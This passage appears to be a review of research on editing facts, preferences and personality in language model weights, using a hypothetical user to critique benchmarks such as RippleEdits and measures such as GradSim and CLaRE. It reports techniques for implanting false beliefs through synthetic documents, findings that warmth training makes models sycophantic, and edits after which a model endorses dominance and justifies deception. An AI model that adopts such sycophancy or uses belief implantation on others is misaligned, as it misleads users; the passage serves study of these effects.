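ROME and its successors all require a subject, and a user's own questions often lack a suitable one. Mara, for example, asks about "my hobby" without giving her name. Huang and colleagues, who proposed weight editing as a lasting way to store preferences, use the type of information as the subject. For a user who likes riding her bike, the subject is "hobby" and the new answer is "cycling". The edit doesn't need her name if she is the only person using that copy of the model.

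They tested this on a dataset they built, User Preference Question Answering (UPQA). It contains more than 1,000 traits, including hobbies, jobs, pets and homes, from a collection of invented personas. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 wrote four questions for each trait. For the cyclist, the first question is direct, "What's my hobby?", and the second rewords it. The third is indirect and asks for a good way to stay active and get around town. The fourth asks which gear to buy for the hobby.

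Plain ROME taught the model to answer the direct question and little else. The researchers compared it with other methods on 100 of the traits, using Llama 3 8B:

| Method | Direct question | Reworded question | Indirect question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98% | 26% | 4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | almost 100% | 95% |
| Adapter (LoRA) | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Preference stated in the prompt | 74% | 73% | 3% |

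To make edits carry over to reworded and indirect questions, Huang and colleagues replaced each single subject and answer with a cluster of related words. The cyclist's subjects include "pastime", "interest" and "activity" as well as "hobby", and her answers include "biking" and "two-wheel travel". Scores on these questions rose with the size of the cluster, although clusters of more than three brought little further gain.

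Clusters widen E, the set of questions an edit concerns, by adding more words that can trigger the edit. Some of those words also appear in questions the edit doesn't concern. An edit attached to "interest" should not change answers about the interest on a car loan, and an edit attached to "hobby" should not lead the model to say that the user's sister cycles. The experiments included no such questions, so the 95% for fine-tuning is hard to interpret. A model that suggested cycling whenever anyone asked what to do would also score well.

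The researchers also used an existing benchmark, PrefEval, to test whether a preference survives a longer conversation. For the prompted models, they stated the preference once, inserted unrelated exchanges, and then asked a question relevant to it. By the eighth turn, these models took account of the preference in fewer than 20% of their answers. The edited models, which received no reminder in the text, kept doing so at a high rate through all ten turns. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers and counted any sign of awareness of the preference as a success.

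This result shows that a preference in the weights does not fade as the conversation grows, but it doesn't establish that weight editing works better than the memory features of current assistants. Those assistants include a profile with every request, whereas the prompted models saw the preference only once, at the start. The study also did not test a retrieval system, such as a memory store. Huang and colleagues explain that their dataset was too small and had no suitable collection of documents to search, and they cite earlier work in which retrieval had the same problem in long conversations. But a user's saved facts are the kind of collection a memory store searches, so the study lacks the most relevant comparison.

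Four general tests checked the edited models for side effects, covering yes-or-no questions, factual questions, school mathematics, and whether one sentence follows from another. Across two models and three editing methods, no score, averaged over five edits, changed by more than 1.4 points. With ROME on Llama 3 8B, for example, the mathematics score fell from 62.0% to 61.5%, and the factual score rose from 84.8% to 85.0%. The test of whether one sentence follows from another could hardly have revealed damage, since the unedited Llama model scored only 39.6% on its true-or-false questions.

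None of the four tests includes a question about the user's other facts, such as her job, pet or home when the edit changed her hobby. The results therefore cannot show whether the model's answers to such questions stayed exactly the same, as Huang and colleagues' definition of locality requires.

### Storing survey opinions as edits

*PersonaEdit* (Huang, Chen and Yen, 2026) used the survey answers of 30 real people from OpinionQA, a dataset based on 15 rounds of American opinion surveys. One question, for example, asks how much the respondent worries about being the victim of a terrorist attack. For each person, the researchers edited 200 answers into a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B, then used that copy to predict the person's answers to other questions, usually more than 700.

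The 200 answers came from a pool of 300. The selection method groups questions that produce similar vectors inside the model and picks typical examples from each group, on the theory that edits transfer between such questions. This method made only a small difference. With 20 edits, accuracy on the other questions was 38.2%, compared with 37.6% for random selection. The number of edits mattered more, although the gains slowed after 120 edits.

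With 200 edits, average accuracy rose from 33.38% to 44.67%, and accuracy improved for all 30 respondents. Prompting the unedited model with basic demographic information and the respondent's three most relevant earlier answers worked about as well, reaching 44.60%. Combining the prompt with the edits reached 47.00%, a statistically significant improvement over the prompt alone. A larger model, GPT-5.4, did better without edits, reaching 51.51% with the same prompt.

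Some of the 11-point gain may have little to do with the respondent's opinions. The model had to write out one of the listed answers, and its score depended on matching the wording. The edits gave it 200 examples of suitable answers, so it could have improved by learning to pick an option and phrase it correctly. It could also have learned which options people choose most often.

Several results suggest that the edited model may not have learned the respondents' opinions. GPT-5.4 mini scored 43.89% without any information about the respondents, almost as much as the edited model. On questions whose answers form a scale, such as "very safe" to "not at all safe", editing raised the share of exact matches from 35.5% to 43.0%. But the average distance between the predicted and actual answers barely changed, from 1.073 to 1.067 steps on the scale. If the model had learned their opinions, its remaining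 wrong answers should arguably have moved closer to the actual ones too.

Answer format is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The prompt with earlier answers already shows the model the format, and adding the edits still raised the score by 2.4 points. This is a rough and probably low estimate of what editing contributes beyond format, because the prompt also conveys some of the person's opinions. A better control would edit the model with a different respondent's answers, since any gain that remained could not come from knowledge of the original respondent.

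A smaller experiment tested whether edited opinions spread within a topic. For ten respondents, the researchers edited 120 answers from the topic with the most questions. They then tested the model on held-out questions from the same topic and on questions from other topics.

| Questions | Average change in accuracy | Range | Respondents better / worse / unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | +49.58 points | +30.83 to +61.67 | 10 / 0 / 0 |
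| Same topic, held out | +1.60 points | −11.76 to +22.58 | 3 / 4 / 3 |
| Other topics | +3.54 points | −1.32 to +7.79 | 9 / 1 / 0 |

Training the model on 120 of a person's opinions on a topic hardly improved its predictions of her other opinions on that topic on average, and it made them worse for four of the ten respondents. Predictions on other topics improved slightly but more consistently, which would make sense if the model had mainly learned how to answer survey questions.

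The numbers for the same topic are uncertain, however. Two more errors in 17 questions would produce a fall of 11.76 points, and seven more correct answers in 31 would produce a rise of 22.58 points. With so few questions, chance could account for much of the range. The individual results listed in the paper's appendix also differ from the summary. They show five respondents getting worse on the same topic and an average change of about −0.5 points. In both versions, the edits brought no reliable improvement on related opinions. Editing in Mara's views on several taxes might therefore leave the model no better at predicting her view on another.

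Huang, Chen and Yen also ran six general language and knowledge tests. The average score was 62.85% before editing and 62.88% after 200 edits with AlphaEdit, but some individual scores changed more. The score for judging whether sentences are grammatical rose from 69.4% to 78.3%, while the score for recognising paraphrases fell from 69.8% to 64.4%. The other four scores each fell by less than two points.

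### Why a general benchmark can miss the damage

The model's answers for one person could have changed a great deal even if every general score had stayed the same. In ROME's formula, an edit changes the values returned for other keys in proportion to how much those keys overlap with the edited one. Questions about geometry or French history mostly use keys with almost no overlap with "Mara" or "hobby", so a general benchmark mainly tests the part of the model that the edit is least likely to affect.

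In their original study, Meng and colleagues checked edits against unrelated facts drawn from a very wide range. They warned that this test was not a sensitive measure of damage, because spillover is most likely among neighbouring subjects. Suresh and Hariharan found that after 2,000 CounterFact edits, the score on related subjects in Llama 3 8B fell from 89.5% to 69.0%. After 2,000 edits from the wider-ranging test, the score on facts that should not have changed went from 31.9% to 32.9%.

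The size of a benchmark can also hide personal changes. If a test of 10,000 questions included 20 about Mara, and an edit made the model get all 20 wrong, the overall score would fall by 0.2 points, which is less than many scores vary between runs. In practice, general benchmarks contain no questions about Mara. Many also accept only a number, a letter or "True" as an answer, so they could not show that the model had started to flatter her.

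A more useful test would compare the model's answers about Mara's job, her sister's hobby and the interest on her car loan before and after the edit to Mara's own hobby. All three answers should stay the same.

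## Measuring how far an edited fact spreads

Asking about Mara's job and her car loan can reveal spillover, but it can't show whether the required changes have happened. A test of an edit has to check for both failures, and a single score can hide which one occurred. Suppose a tester asks ten questions after Mara moves to Portland, and five of the answers should change. If the edit was too weak to change any answers, the model scores 50%, because its answers about things like her job and her taste in films are still correct. If the edit was so broad that the model also places her sister and her employer in Portland, it may score 50% too, because it gets only the five answers that should change right.

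### RippleEdits

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "ripple effect" for edits and a benchmark, RippleEdits, that measures several kinds of ripple effect. Earlier tests had mostly checked whether a model gave the new answer, including to rephrased questions, and whether unrelated facts stayed the same. RippleEdits adds questions about facts that follow from the edit.

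The researchers took their facts from Wikidata, where each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object. For each of 54 relations, they wrote down by hand which other relations depend on it. If a person's mother changes, for example, the person's siblings may change too. Some of the edits are true facts that had only recently entered Wikidata, and the others are false, such as London as the capital of France. The paper reports 5,000 edits in total, although the three groups it lists (2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects) add up to 4,000. On average, an edit comes with 19 to 27 questions.

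The questions fall under six criteria. The table illustrates each one with Mara, who in these examples owns a dog called Biscuit. The scores come from testing LLaMA, a model with 7 billion weights, on public facts about popular subjects. "In context" means in-context editing, where the researchers put the new fact before the question in a sentence beginning "Imagine that".

| Criterion | Question after Mara's move | Right answer | ROME | In context |
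|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Which state does Mara live in? | Oregon, because Portland is in Oregon | 22.0% | 57.2% |
| Compositionality I (facts about the new object) | What sales tax does Mara's home city charge? | None | 37.4% | 85.1% |
| Compositionality II (facts that lead to the subject) | Where does Biscuit's owner live? | Portland | 16.2% | 67.6% |
| Subject aliasing | Where do I live? (asked by Mara) | Portland | 100% | 100% |
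| Preservation | Which cities other than Portland has Mara lived in? | Seattle, as before | 100% | 100% |
| Relation specificity | What is Mara's job? | The same as before | 20.6% | 78.0% |

The top four criteria test required changes and the bottom two test spillover. Averaged over all six, ROME scored 49.4% and in-context editing 81.3%. ROME's average includes perfect scores for aliases and preservation, and on the other four criteria it averaged 24%. Most required changes did not happen, and the model lost nearly four in five of the facts about the subject that should have stayed the same. The preservation score deserves little weight, because the benchmark has only about one such question for every two edits. On random facts, ROME's preservation score was 17.8%.

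Cohen and colleagues also tested MEMIT and MEND. In MEND, a second network learns to turn an ordinary training step into a small local edit. On GPT-2 XL, the averages for ROME, MEMIT and MEND ranged from 38.8% to 58.0%, depending on the method and the group of facts. In-context editing beat ROME in five of the six comparisons on larger models. The exception was recent facts on GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights, where ROME scored 71.4% and in-context editing 69.9%.

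These scores cover only edits that took effect and questions the model answered correctly beforehand. They therefore measure how well a successful edit spreads, and a method that often fails to insert the fact could still score well.

When the model failed, it seldom gave the old answer. Among 200 failures with ROME on LLaMA, it gave the old answer in 20.5%, declined to answer in 45% and gave a new wrong answer in 34.5%. With in-context editing, it declined in 71% of failures and gave a new wrong answer in 18%. The difference would matter to Mara because she can supply her commute time if the assistant declines to answer, but she may act on a wrong time without noticing.

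Models were worse at getting the logical consequences of an edit right when the subject was popular. On GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalisation for random facts and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because more facts depend on an edit to a well-known subject. In a personal model, the user is like a well-known subject, because most of the recorded facts concern her. The comparison is imperfect, since training text mentions popular subjects often and Mara hardly at all.

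The benchmark tests only facts within two steps of an edit's subject or object. It wouldn't detect, for example, whether editing the capital of France also changed the model's answer for the population of Poland.

### Scoring the two failures separately

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, replaced the combined average with two rates:

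Positive ripple rate = required changes that happened / all required changes

Negative ripple rate = facts that were right before the edit and wrong after it / all facts that should stay the same

A good edit has a high positive rate and a low negative rate. Across five editing methods on GPT-J, the positive rate averaged 62.5% and the negative rate 64.7%. AlphaEdit made more of the required changes than ROME (66.8% against 60.5%), but it also damaged more of the facts that should have stayed the same (71.2% against 65.9%). Averaging the positive rate with the share of undamaged facts would make the two methods look almost identical, at 47.8% for AlphaEdit and 47.3% for ROME.

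The researchers then built an editing method that addresses both failures. It plans the new values for the edited fact and its related facts together, before it changes any weights. One penalty discourages very different values for facts with similar keys. Another limits how much the method changes facts whose keys overlap with those of facts it should preserve. If the planned values would not produce the intended answers, the method rejects the edit.

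On Llama 3 8B, this method scored 72.1% for logical generalisation and 72.4% for relation specificity, compared with 60.5% and 55.7% for AlphaEdit. When the researchers removed the penalty that protects preserved facts, relation specificity fell to 56.1%, while logical generalisation hardly changed. Removing the other penalty lowered logical generalisation to 61.2% and relation specificity only to 68.3%. The two failures therefore have largely different remedies.

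The method rejected 3.7% of the edits, and it inserted the edited fact itself slightly less often than AlphaEdit did. All the methods in this comparison received a list of related facts to change along with each edit. The scores therefore partly measure whether a method can insert consequences that someone else has worked out. Mara would still need software to work out that her move affects her commute.

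### Questions that combine several facts

MQuAKE, another benchmark from 2023, tests whether an edited model can answer questions that depend on a chain of two to four facts. A question about Mara might ask for the capital of the state where she lives. The model has to connect Mara to Portland, Portland to Oregon and Oregon to Salem. Before she moved, the answer was Olympia. One part of MQuAKE uses false facts and another uses real changes over time.

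The best recent results on these questions come from systems that don't change the model's weights. *EchoEdit* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that first builds a map of the facts around an edit, using an external database and related facts that the model can recall. A language model then writes rules for which facts to update, add or remove. To answer a question, a smaller model, trained on the output of a larger one, splits it into simple steps. At each step, the software looks up an answer in the map and gets another from the language model, with the edited fact in its prompt. If the two answers disagree, another component picks the one that fits the edit better.

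The table shows the accuracy of four methods on Llama 3.1 8B. DecKER, the strongest of the older systems, plans its reasoning steps separately from inserting the new facts.

| Test | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | DecKER | EchoEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQuAKE, false facts | 7.1% | 7.4% | 58.2% | 68.6% |
| MQuAKE, real changes | 45.3% | 43.6% | 81.7% | 89.4% |
| RippleEdits, popular | 8.0% | 8.2% | 46.8% | 53.1% |
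| RippleEdits, random | 9.4% | 9.1% | 45.9% | 53.7% |

The large gap between the weight-editing methods and the others agrees with the original RippleEdits result. The scores cannot be compared with those of Cohen and colleagues, because Shi and colleagues used the benchmark to test multi-step question answering. EchoEdit did not score highest in every test. On Qwen2.5 7B, an older method called EditCoT scored 75.3% on real changes, compared with 74.8% for EchoEdit.

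Most of EchoEdit's advantage depends on the map. Without it, accuracy on false facts fell from 68.6% to 32.8%. A personal version would need a similar map of Mara's life, which no public database contains.

It would also need careful rules. In an example from the paper, the system corrects a man's birthplace from Kenya to Hawaii, and a rule then changes his nationality and citizenship to American. That inference is often reasonable, but birthplace does not always determine citizenship. A similar rule might record a new office for Mara because she moved, when she now works remotely.

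### Predicting which answers will change

Testing thousands of answers after every edit is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to predict which ones will change. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, proposed gradient similarity, or GradSim. The gradient of an answer is a list with one number for each weight in the model, which gives the effect of a small increase in that weight on the answer's probability. For two facts x and y, with questions q and answers a,

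GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(a_x | q_x), ∇P(a_y | q_y)).

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In a model with only two weights, the gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. If an edit moves the weights a short distance along the gradient of x, the probability of the answer to y changes by roughly the product of that distance, the length of y's gradient, and GradSim. ROME and MEMIT do not follow the gradient exactly, so the researchers had to test whether GradSim predicts their effects.

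In GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, edits spread better to related facts that had a higher GradSim with the edited fact. The Pearson correlation, which is 1 when all points lie on a rising straight line, reached 0.85. The points formed two clusters, which the researchers attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. Some of the correlation may therefore come from the gap between the clusters. If so, GradSim would be less useful for ranking facts within either cluster.

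A high GradSim also does not mean the change is correct. After an edit made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models completed even "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The statement and its negation had very similar gradients, so the edit affected both. The models also tended to give "Syria" as the language he speaks. Conversely, in a bilingual model, an edit in English hardly carried over to Chinese, and GradSim between the two languages was close to zero. If Mara edited her city in English and then asked about it in Spanish, she might get the old answer.

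For facts that should stay the same, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in the answer's probability. On this evidence, GradSim is better at predicting where required changes will succeed than at predicting spillover.

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, developed a cheaper measure, CLaRE, which compares the model's internal vectors instead of gradients:

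CLaRE(i, j) = cos(h_i, h_j).

Here h is the vector at the last word of a fact's subject, taken from the deepest layer that causal tracing identifies as important for recalling facts. For Llama 3 8B, this vector takes up about 16 kilobytes, compared with about 32 gigabytes for a gradient. Computing CLaRE was also 2.7 times as fast on average.

For each of three models, the researchers chose 1,000 pairs consisting of an edited fact and another fact. They applied five editing methods and measured how much the model's output for the other fact changed. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the pairs' ranking by CLaRE and their ranking by actual change. The correlation ranged from 0.70 to 0.92 for CLaRE and from 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim.

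These correlations may be higher than an ordinary user's edits would produce, because the researchers picked pairs that covered a wide range of changes under AlphaEdit. Most randomly chosen pairs would probably show little change and be harder to rank. The paper also reports inconsistent results for Llama 3. For the same measure of change, the correlations run from 0.80 to 0.88 in one table and from 0.62 to 0.71 in another. Even the lower figures exceed GradSim's 0.39 to 0.47.

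CLaRE predicts how large a change will be, but not whether the change is wanted. It shows that the facts at risk are often about subjects other than the one edited. In GPT-J, Kate Winslet's citizenship had a similarity above 0.7 with 1,257 of the 11,427 facts in the collection. In one cluster of closely linked facts, 87.9% of the links connected facts about different subjects. A test limited to facts about the edited person would miss those about other subjects.

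The positive and negative ripple rates help explain why one similarity score cannot predict both required changes and unwanted damage. Huang, Liu and colleagues grouped edits by how close the keys of the edited fact and its neighbours were. Required changes succeeded most often at moderate closeness and could become less frequent when the keys were very close but the facts needed different values. Damage to facts that should stay the same increased with closeness and was greater where many such facts were crowded together. Like the GradSim and CLaRE results, these are correlations in naturally occurring facts, so they do not establish what causes an edit to spread.

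### Damage at a distance

In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured how the damage from unlearning changes with distance from a topic, whereas all the studies above start from pairs of facts. Unlearning aims to remove knowledge from a model without replacing it. They extracted 584 seed topics from a set of questions about biological weapons. For each topic, software retrieved up to 1,000 related Wikipedia articles, and a language model wrote five multiple-choice questions about each article. Removing duplicates left 352,961 questions.

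The researchers define a ripple curve as

R(x) = average of (accuracy before unlearning − accuracy after unlearning) over topics at distance x.

The distance between two topics is measured by comparing numerical representations of their Wikipedia articles. The 2001 anthrax attacks, for example, are close to *Bacillus anthracis* and far from most of Wikipedia. In a separate check, people who saw one close and one distant topic picked the closer one 85% to 97% of the time. However, the method makes some odd connections, such as placing the herbicide Agent Orange near an album of that name and the colour orange.

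Eight unlearning methods applied to Llama 3 8B all reduced accuracy most near the removed topics. With most methods, accuracy recovered as topics became more distant, but TAR and GradDiff left it low even for distant topics. How accuracy changed with distance depended more on the method than on the model. Two of the eight methods produced nearly the same curve in each of the other models the researchers tried them on. Earlier studies had tested the same eight methods on a general knowledge benchmark and reported little loss.

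Removal was also incomplete. The models did much worse on the original questions than on new questions about closely related topics, or even on differently worded questions about the same topic. A developer who tested only the original questions could wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

For personal models, these results apply most directly to deletion. If Mara had the record of her missed rent payments removed from a model's weights, questions about her rent might still reveal it, while the model's knowledge of her other bills might get worse. The results apply less to Edit 1, which replaces one city with another. After a replacement, the model should answer some nearby questions differently, and a curve that measures accuracy only against the old answers would count those changes as damage.

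### How deeply a model holds an edited fact

An edit can reach all the right answers and still collapse when someone questions it. Slocum and colleagues, whose false claim about baking cakes at 450°F appeared earlier, call the missing quality belief depth. They tested it with 24 false facts, ranging from plausible news events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Most of their tests used Llama 3.3 70B, and they examined three properties:

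- **Use in reasoning.** The model had to apply the fact without a direct question about it, for example by writing code for a smart oven or estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment.
- **Resistance to challenge.** The researchers told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that contained the fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns.
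- **Internal representation.** They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal vectors. They then checked how the probes classified the implanted fact.

They compared a persuasive prompt, AlphaEdit, and synthetic document finetuning, which further trains the model on 40,000 invented documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

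| Method | Use in reasoning | Resistance to challenge | Internal representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive prompt | Good, except for the least plausible facts | Poor | Resembles a true statement on standard probes, but stricter probes detect it |
| AlphaEdit | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Synthetic document finetuning | Good, except for the least plausible facts | Good, except for the least plausible facts | Resembles a true statement on standard probes, and the most plausible facts also pass stricter ones |

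AlphaEdit often inserted one aspect of a fact without the rest, the same surface change that RippleEdits found in weight editing. The comparison put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because each fact came with several paragraphs of background that the researchers had to break into single-sentence edits. The invented documents, by contrast, could present the whole story in many forms.

Training examples for the stricter probes included other implanted facts, both true and false. These probes detected none of the false events dated after the model's training data ended, and missed three of the five dated just before. Even when a probe detects a false event, the model may still believe it, because the probe may be picking up some quirk of the invented documents.

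Deeper training also has side effects. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model without the ordinary web pages and a marker that set the invented documents apart, it brought up the implanted fact too readily in unrelated answers. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that models trained on documents about one false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as the fictional Ondari River. The models' scores on three general benchmarks showed no clear change, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

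To avoid training a new model for every fact, Sutradhar and Roger trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts. They put the relevant fact in a prompt before each document so that the model would learn to believe whatever the prompt supplied. On simple questions about facts it had not seen in training, the share of answers that treated the supplied fact as the model's own knowledge rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. When challenged repeatedly, the model still gave up its beliefs more often than models trained on a single fact. It also did worse on events dated after its original training, because it tended to name the prompt as its source.

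Private facts resemble those later events because the model learned nothing about either in training. But Mara might want the assistant to name its source, which counted as a failure in this experiment. If it says "your profile lists Portland", she has a chance to notice that the profile is wrong.

### Applying these tests to private facts

Researchers could adapt RippleEdits to a user by replacing Wikidata with her memory store. They would list the records that depend on her home city, write a rule for each, and ask the model questions before and after she moves. Some rules would always hold, such as the rule that a Portland resident lives in Oregon, but many would hold only sometimes. She may keep her Seattle dentist after moving to Portland, for example, so the test would need to accept "I don't know" or a clarifying question as a good answer.

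A ripple curve for Mara could use her saved conversations instead of Wikipedia. With a few hundred records, each point would be based on only a handful of questions. Similar subject matter is also a weak guide to what an edit should affect. Her voter registration and car insurance have little in common with a note that she lives in Portland, yet both may have to change after the move.

GradSim and CLaRE need the model's weights and predict the effects of changing them, so they would not help with edits to a profile. CLaRE also cannot distinguish between facts about one person when they are phrased like "Mara lives in" and "Mara prefers". As with MEMIT's keys, these phrases produce the same vector, so CLaRE gives them a similarity of 1 and would predict that any given edit affects all such facts equally.

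Resistance to challenge also needs a different standard. The assistant should keep Portland if a stranger's email claims that Mara lives in Denver, but it should accept the correction immediately if Mara herself says she has moved there. A test that rewards the model for keeping Portland in both cases would reward stale memory. None of these tests would show whether an edit had made the assistant's advice more flattering, so checking for that requires audits of free text.

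The answer key is the hardest part to replace. Cohen and colleagues could take the right answers from Wikidata, which is independent of the model. For answers about Mara, the assistant's own records may be the only source. If they still contain her light rail commute from Capitol Hill, a test based on them will mark the outdated answer as correct.

Researchers can avoid this by inventing users and writing down everything about them, much as Hase and colleagues built an artificial world with known answers. But invented users are tidier than real people, whose records contain gaps and contradictions. To check facts about a real user, the tester has to ask her or find outside evidence. A landlord's ledger could show how many rent payments Mara missed, but not whether she is good with money.

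## Changing preferences and values, and the effect on the model's conduct

After a preference edit such as Edit 2, which replaces "wants blunt feedback" with "wants gentle feedback", many replies are equally acceptable. "The total in column D looks a little high" and "Nice layout, though I'd check column D" are both gentle, and no record like a ledger can settle what a good reply looks like. By contrast, a tester can usually write down the right answer in advance after a fact edit. For example, a ledger can settle how many payments Mara missed, and a Portland resident pays no sales tax on a bicycle.

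A preference edit also affects more replies than a factual edit does. Mara's home city matters when she asks about shops, taxes or travel, but the kind of feedback she prefers matters whenever she shows the assistant her work or plans. The strict definition of locality fits such an edit poorly, because the edit should change a reply's tone without changing its accuracy.

A tester could check the two parts separately by planting five errors in a spreadsheet and asking for feedback before and after the edit. The wording should be gentler after the edit, but both replies should mention all five errors. If the gentler reply mentions only three, the edit has affected accuracy as well as tone. Some cases would remain debatable, because a kind human reviewer might mention a wrong total but not a typo in a heading, and Mara didn't specify in her edit whether she wants that.

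### Training a model to be warm

Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher tested a similar change in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025). They trained five language models on ordinary conversations in which another model had rewritten the answers to sound warmer while keeping their meaning. None of the training data was meant to be false or harmful.

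The warm models nevertheless had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the original models on tasks that included factual questions, medical questions and conspiracy theories. They were also about 40% more likely to agree with a false belief that the user had stated, especially when the user sounded sad. Their scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. Models trained in the same way to sound colder did not lose accuracy like this, so further training alone does not explain the errors. One plausible explanation is that warm people in the models' original training text often avoid contradicting others, so a model learns the two habits together.

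Mara asked for a smaller change than the one in the experiment. She still wanted criticism, delivered gently, and a line in a profile does not retrain the model. But the experiment does show that training on harmless examples of a new tone can make a model less accurate, even when the people who prepared the examples tried to keep the content fixed.

### Editing a personality

Weight editing can also target the model's own character. *Personality Editing for Language Models through Relevant Knowledge Editing* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced PALETTE, a method that treats a personality trait like a set of facts. The traits come from the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire that sorts people along four pairs of opposites. One pair is Thinking (deciding by logic and objective criteria) and Feeling (deciding by personal values and the effect on other people).

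To strengthen a model's Thinking trait, the researchers tested whether emotional or factual arguments persuaded it more. If it tended to complete "I usually feel more persuaded by" with "emotionally", they edited its weights so that it chose "factual" instead. They used twelve such edits to change one trait, made with MEMIT or a more stable version of ROME. The edited model then replied to everyday remarks, such as a comment about a good day at work, and GPT-4o judged which trait each reply expressed.

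| Model and target trait | Unedited | Prompt only | Edit only (ROME version) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Thinking | 36.5% | 30.5% | 62.0% | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Feeling | 63.5% | 72.3% | 72.6% | 77.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Thinking | 38.1% | 58.5% | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Mistral 7B, Feeling | 61.9% | 78.6% | 66.4% | 79.1% |

The edits worked best on the smaller model, where a prompt did not increase the Thinking trait. On the larger model, a prompt changed both traits much more than the edits did, and using the edits along with the prompt added less than one point. This is mildly good news for assistants that store preferences as text.

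Hwang and colleagues also told the edited models to show the opposite trait. When they asked the Feeling-edited Qwen model for a Thinking reply, GPT-4o judged its reply more Thinking than the unedited model's in only 12% of comparisons. The researchers count this resistance as robustness, but it could be a nuisance for Mara, since an assistant edited to be gentle might stay gentle when she asks for a harsh review.

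The checks for side effects measured how natural and coherent the replies were and how well the model wrote short programs. Most edits changed these scores little. The unedited Qwen model solved 14% of the programming problems, and the edited versions solved 10% to 14%. The edit towards Perceiving, the Myers-Briggs term for a flexible and spontaneous style, lowered all three scores the most. The published results give each edited model's score only on the trait it was edited for and its opposite, so they do not show whether an edit towards Thinking also made the model more introverted, or whether one towards Feeling made it agree more with false claims.

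One reason to suspect such spillover is that every PALETTE edit uses "I" or "me" as its subject. ROME edits spill over to overlapping keys, and the keys for "I" in different sentences about the model itself probably overlap a good deal. Feeling is also a poor stand-in for gentleness because it concerns how someone reaches a decision. An assistant edited towards it might judge the builder's quote differently as well as describe it more kindly.

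### A small preference with an unrelated effect

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a side effect of a preference with no moral content. They first looked for a direction in the internal vectors of Qwen3-8B that indicates whether the model's current approach is likely to succeed. They generated 300 conversations in which an assistant had to guess a hidden rule, such as "include a metaphor", and received +1 or −1 after each attempt. They then compared the vectors just before and just after the words that satisfied the rule. When they shifted the model's vectors along this direction, it corrected itself less often on mathematics problems and explained less in its programs.

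They then trained 50 copies of the model to pick one arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", from a short list. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour one over the other. The target word had the highest value on this scale in 21% of trials before training, about the rate expected by chance, and in 36.2% after training.

The preference also affected programming. Jiang and colleagues gave 20 of the trained copies 225 programming problems and asked them to use the preferred word when naming things in the program. The programs became shorter, with fewer comments and fewer type hints (notes about what kind of data a piece of code expects). Asking for other words did not do this, and in copies trained to avoid a word, using that word had the opposite effect. The researchers interpret this as misplaced confidence, since using a rewarded word seems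 to make the model treat the rest of its work as going well.

Shorter programs are not necessarily worse, and the effect appeared only when the word was in use. But if training rewarded gentle phrasing in the same way, an assistant might check its own work less whenever it was being gentle. Nobody has tested this, and a test that measured only tone would not detect it.

### Ten fact edits and an audit of free text

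Fact edits can change conduct too. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, used ROME to make ten edits to Llama 3 8B, one after another. The edits were harmless and unrelated to values. One changed Abel Seyler's place of death to Tirana, and another changed the year a class of British steam locomotives entered service. The edits did well on the usual measures. The score for giving the new answers rose from 35.8% to 98.3%, and the score for keeping facts about similar subjects stable was 80.3%.

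The researchers then compared the edited and unedited models without deciding in advance what to look for. Their audit has three stages:

1. **Collect answers.** Both models respond freely to the same prompts, which are grouped by topic. One set contains statements from 135 categories of belief and personality, such as neuroticism or the desire for a large following, and asks whether the model would say each one.
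2. **Describe and test the difference.** For each group, GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each model and writes a short description of how they differ. A second language model receives this description and one new answer at a time, without knowing its source, and scores which model probably wrote it. The researchers keep a description only if these scores separate the two models better than chance, with a statistical correction for testing many descriptions at once.
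3. **Summarise.** GPT-5 reads the confirmed descriptions and lists recurring themes.

The table gives averages over three runs. The last column is the probability that the second model correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair of answers, one from each model. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Prompts | Descriptions tested | Confirmed | Correct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality and belief statements | 135 | 41.0 | 0.63 |
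| Openings of Wikipedia sentences | 50 | 37.3 | 0.71 |
| Questions that invite common misconceptions | 15 | 12.7 | 0.71 |

GPT-5 found three main themes in the edited model's output. The model often answered as if it were conducting a psychological assessment, using diagnostic labels and rating scales. It drifted towards the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and routinely turned entertainers into political figures when completing sentences about them. It also endorsed dominance more often and was more willing to justify harm or deception.

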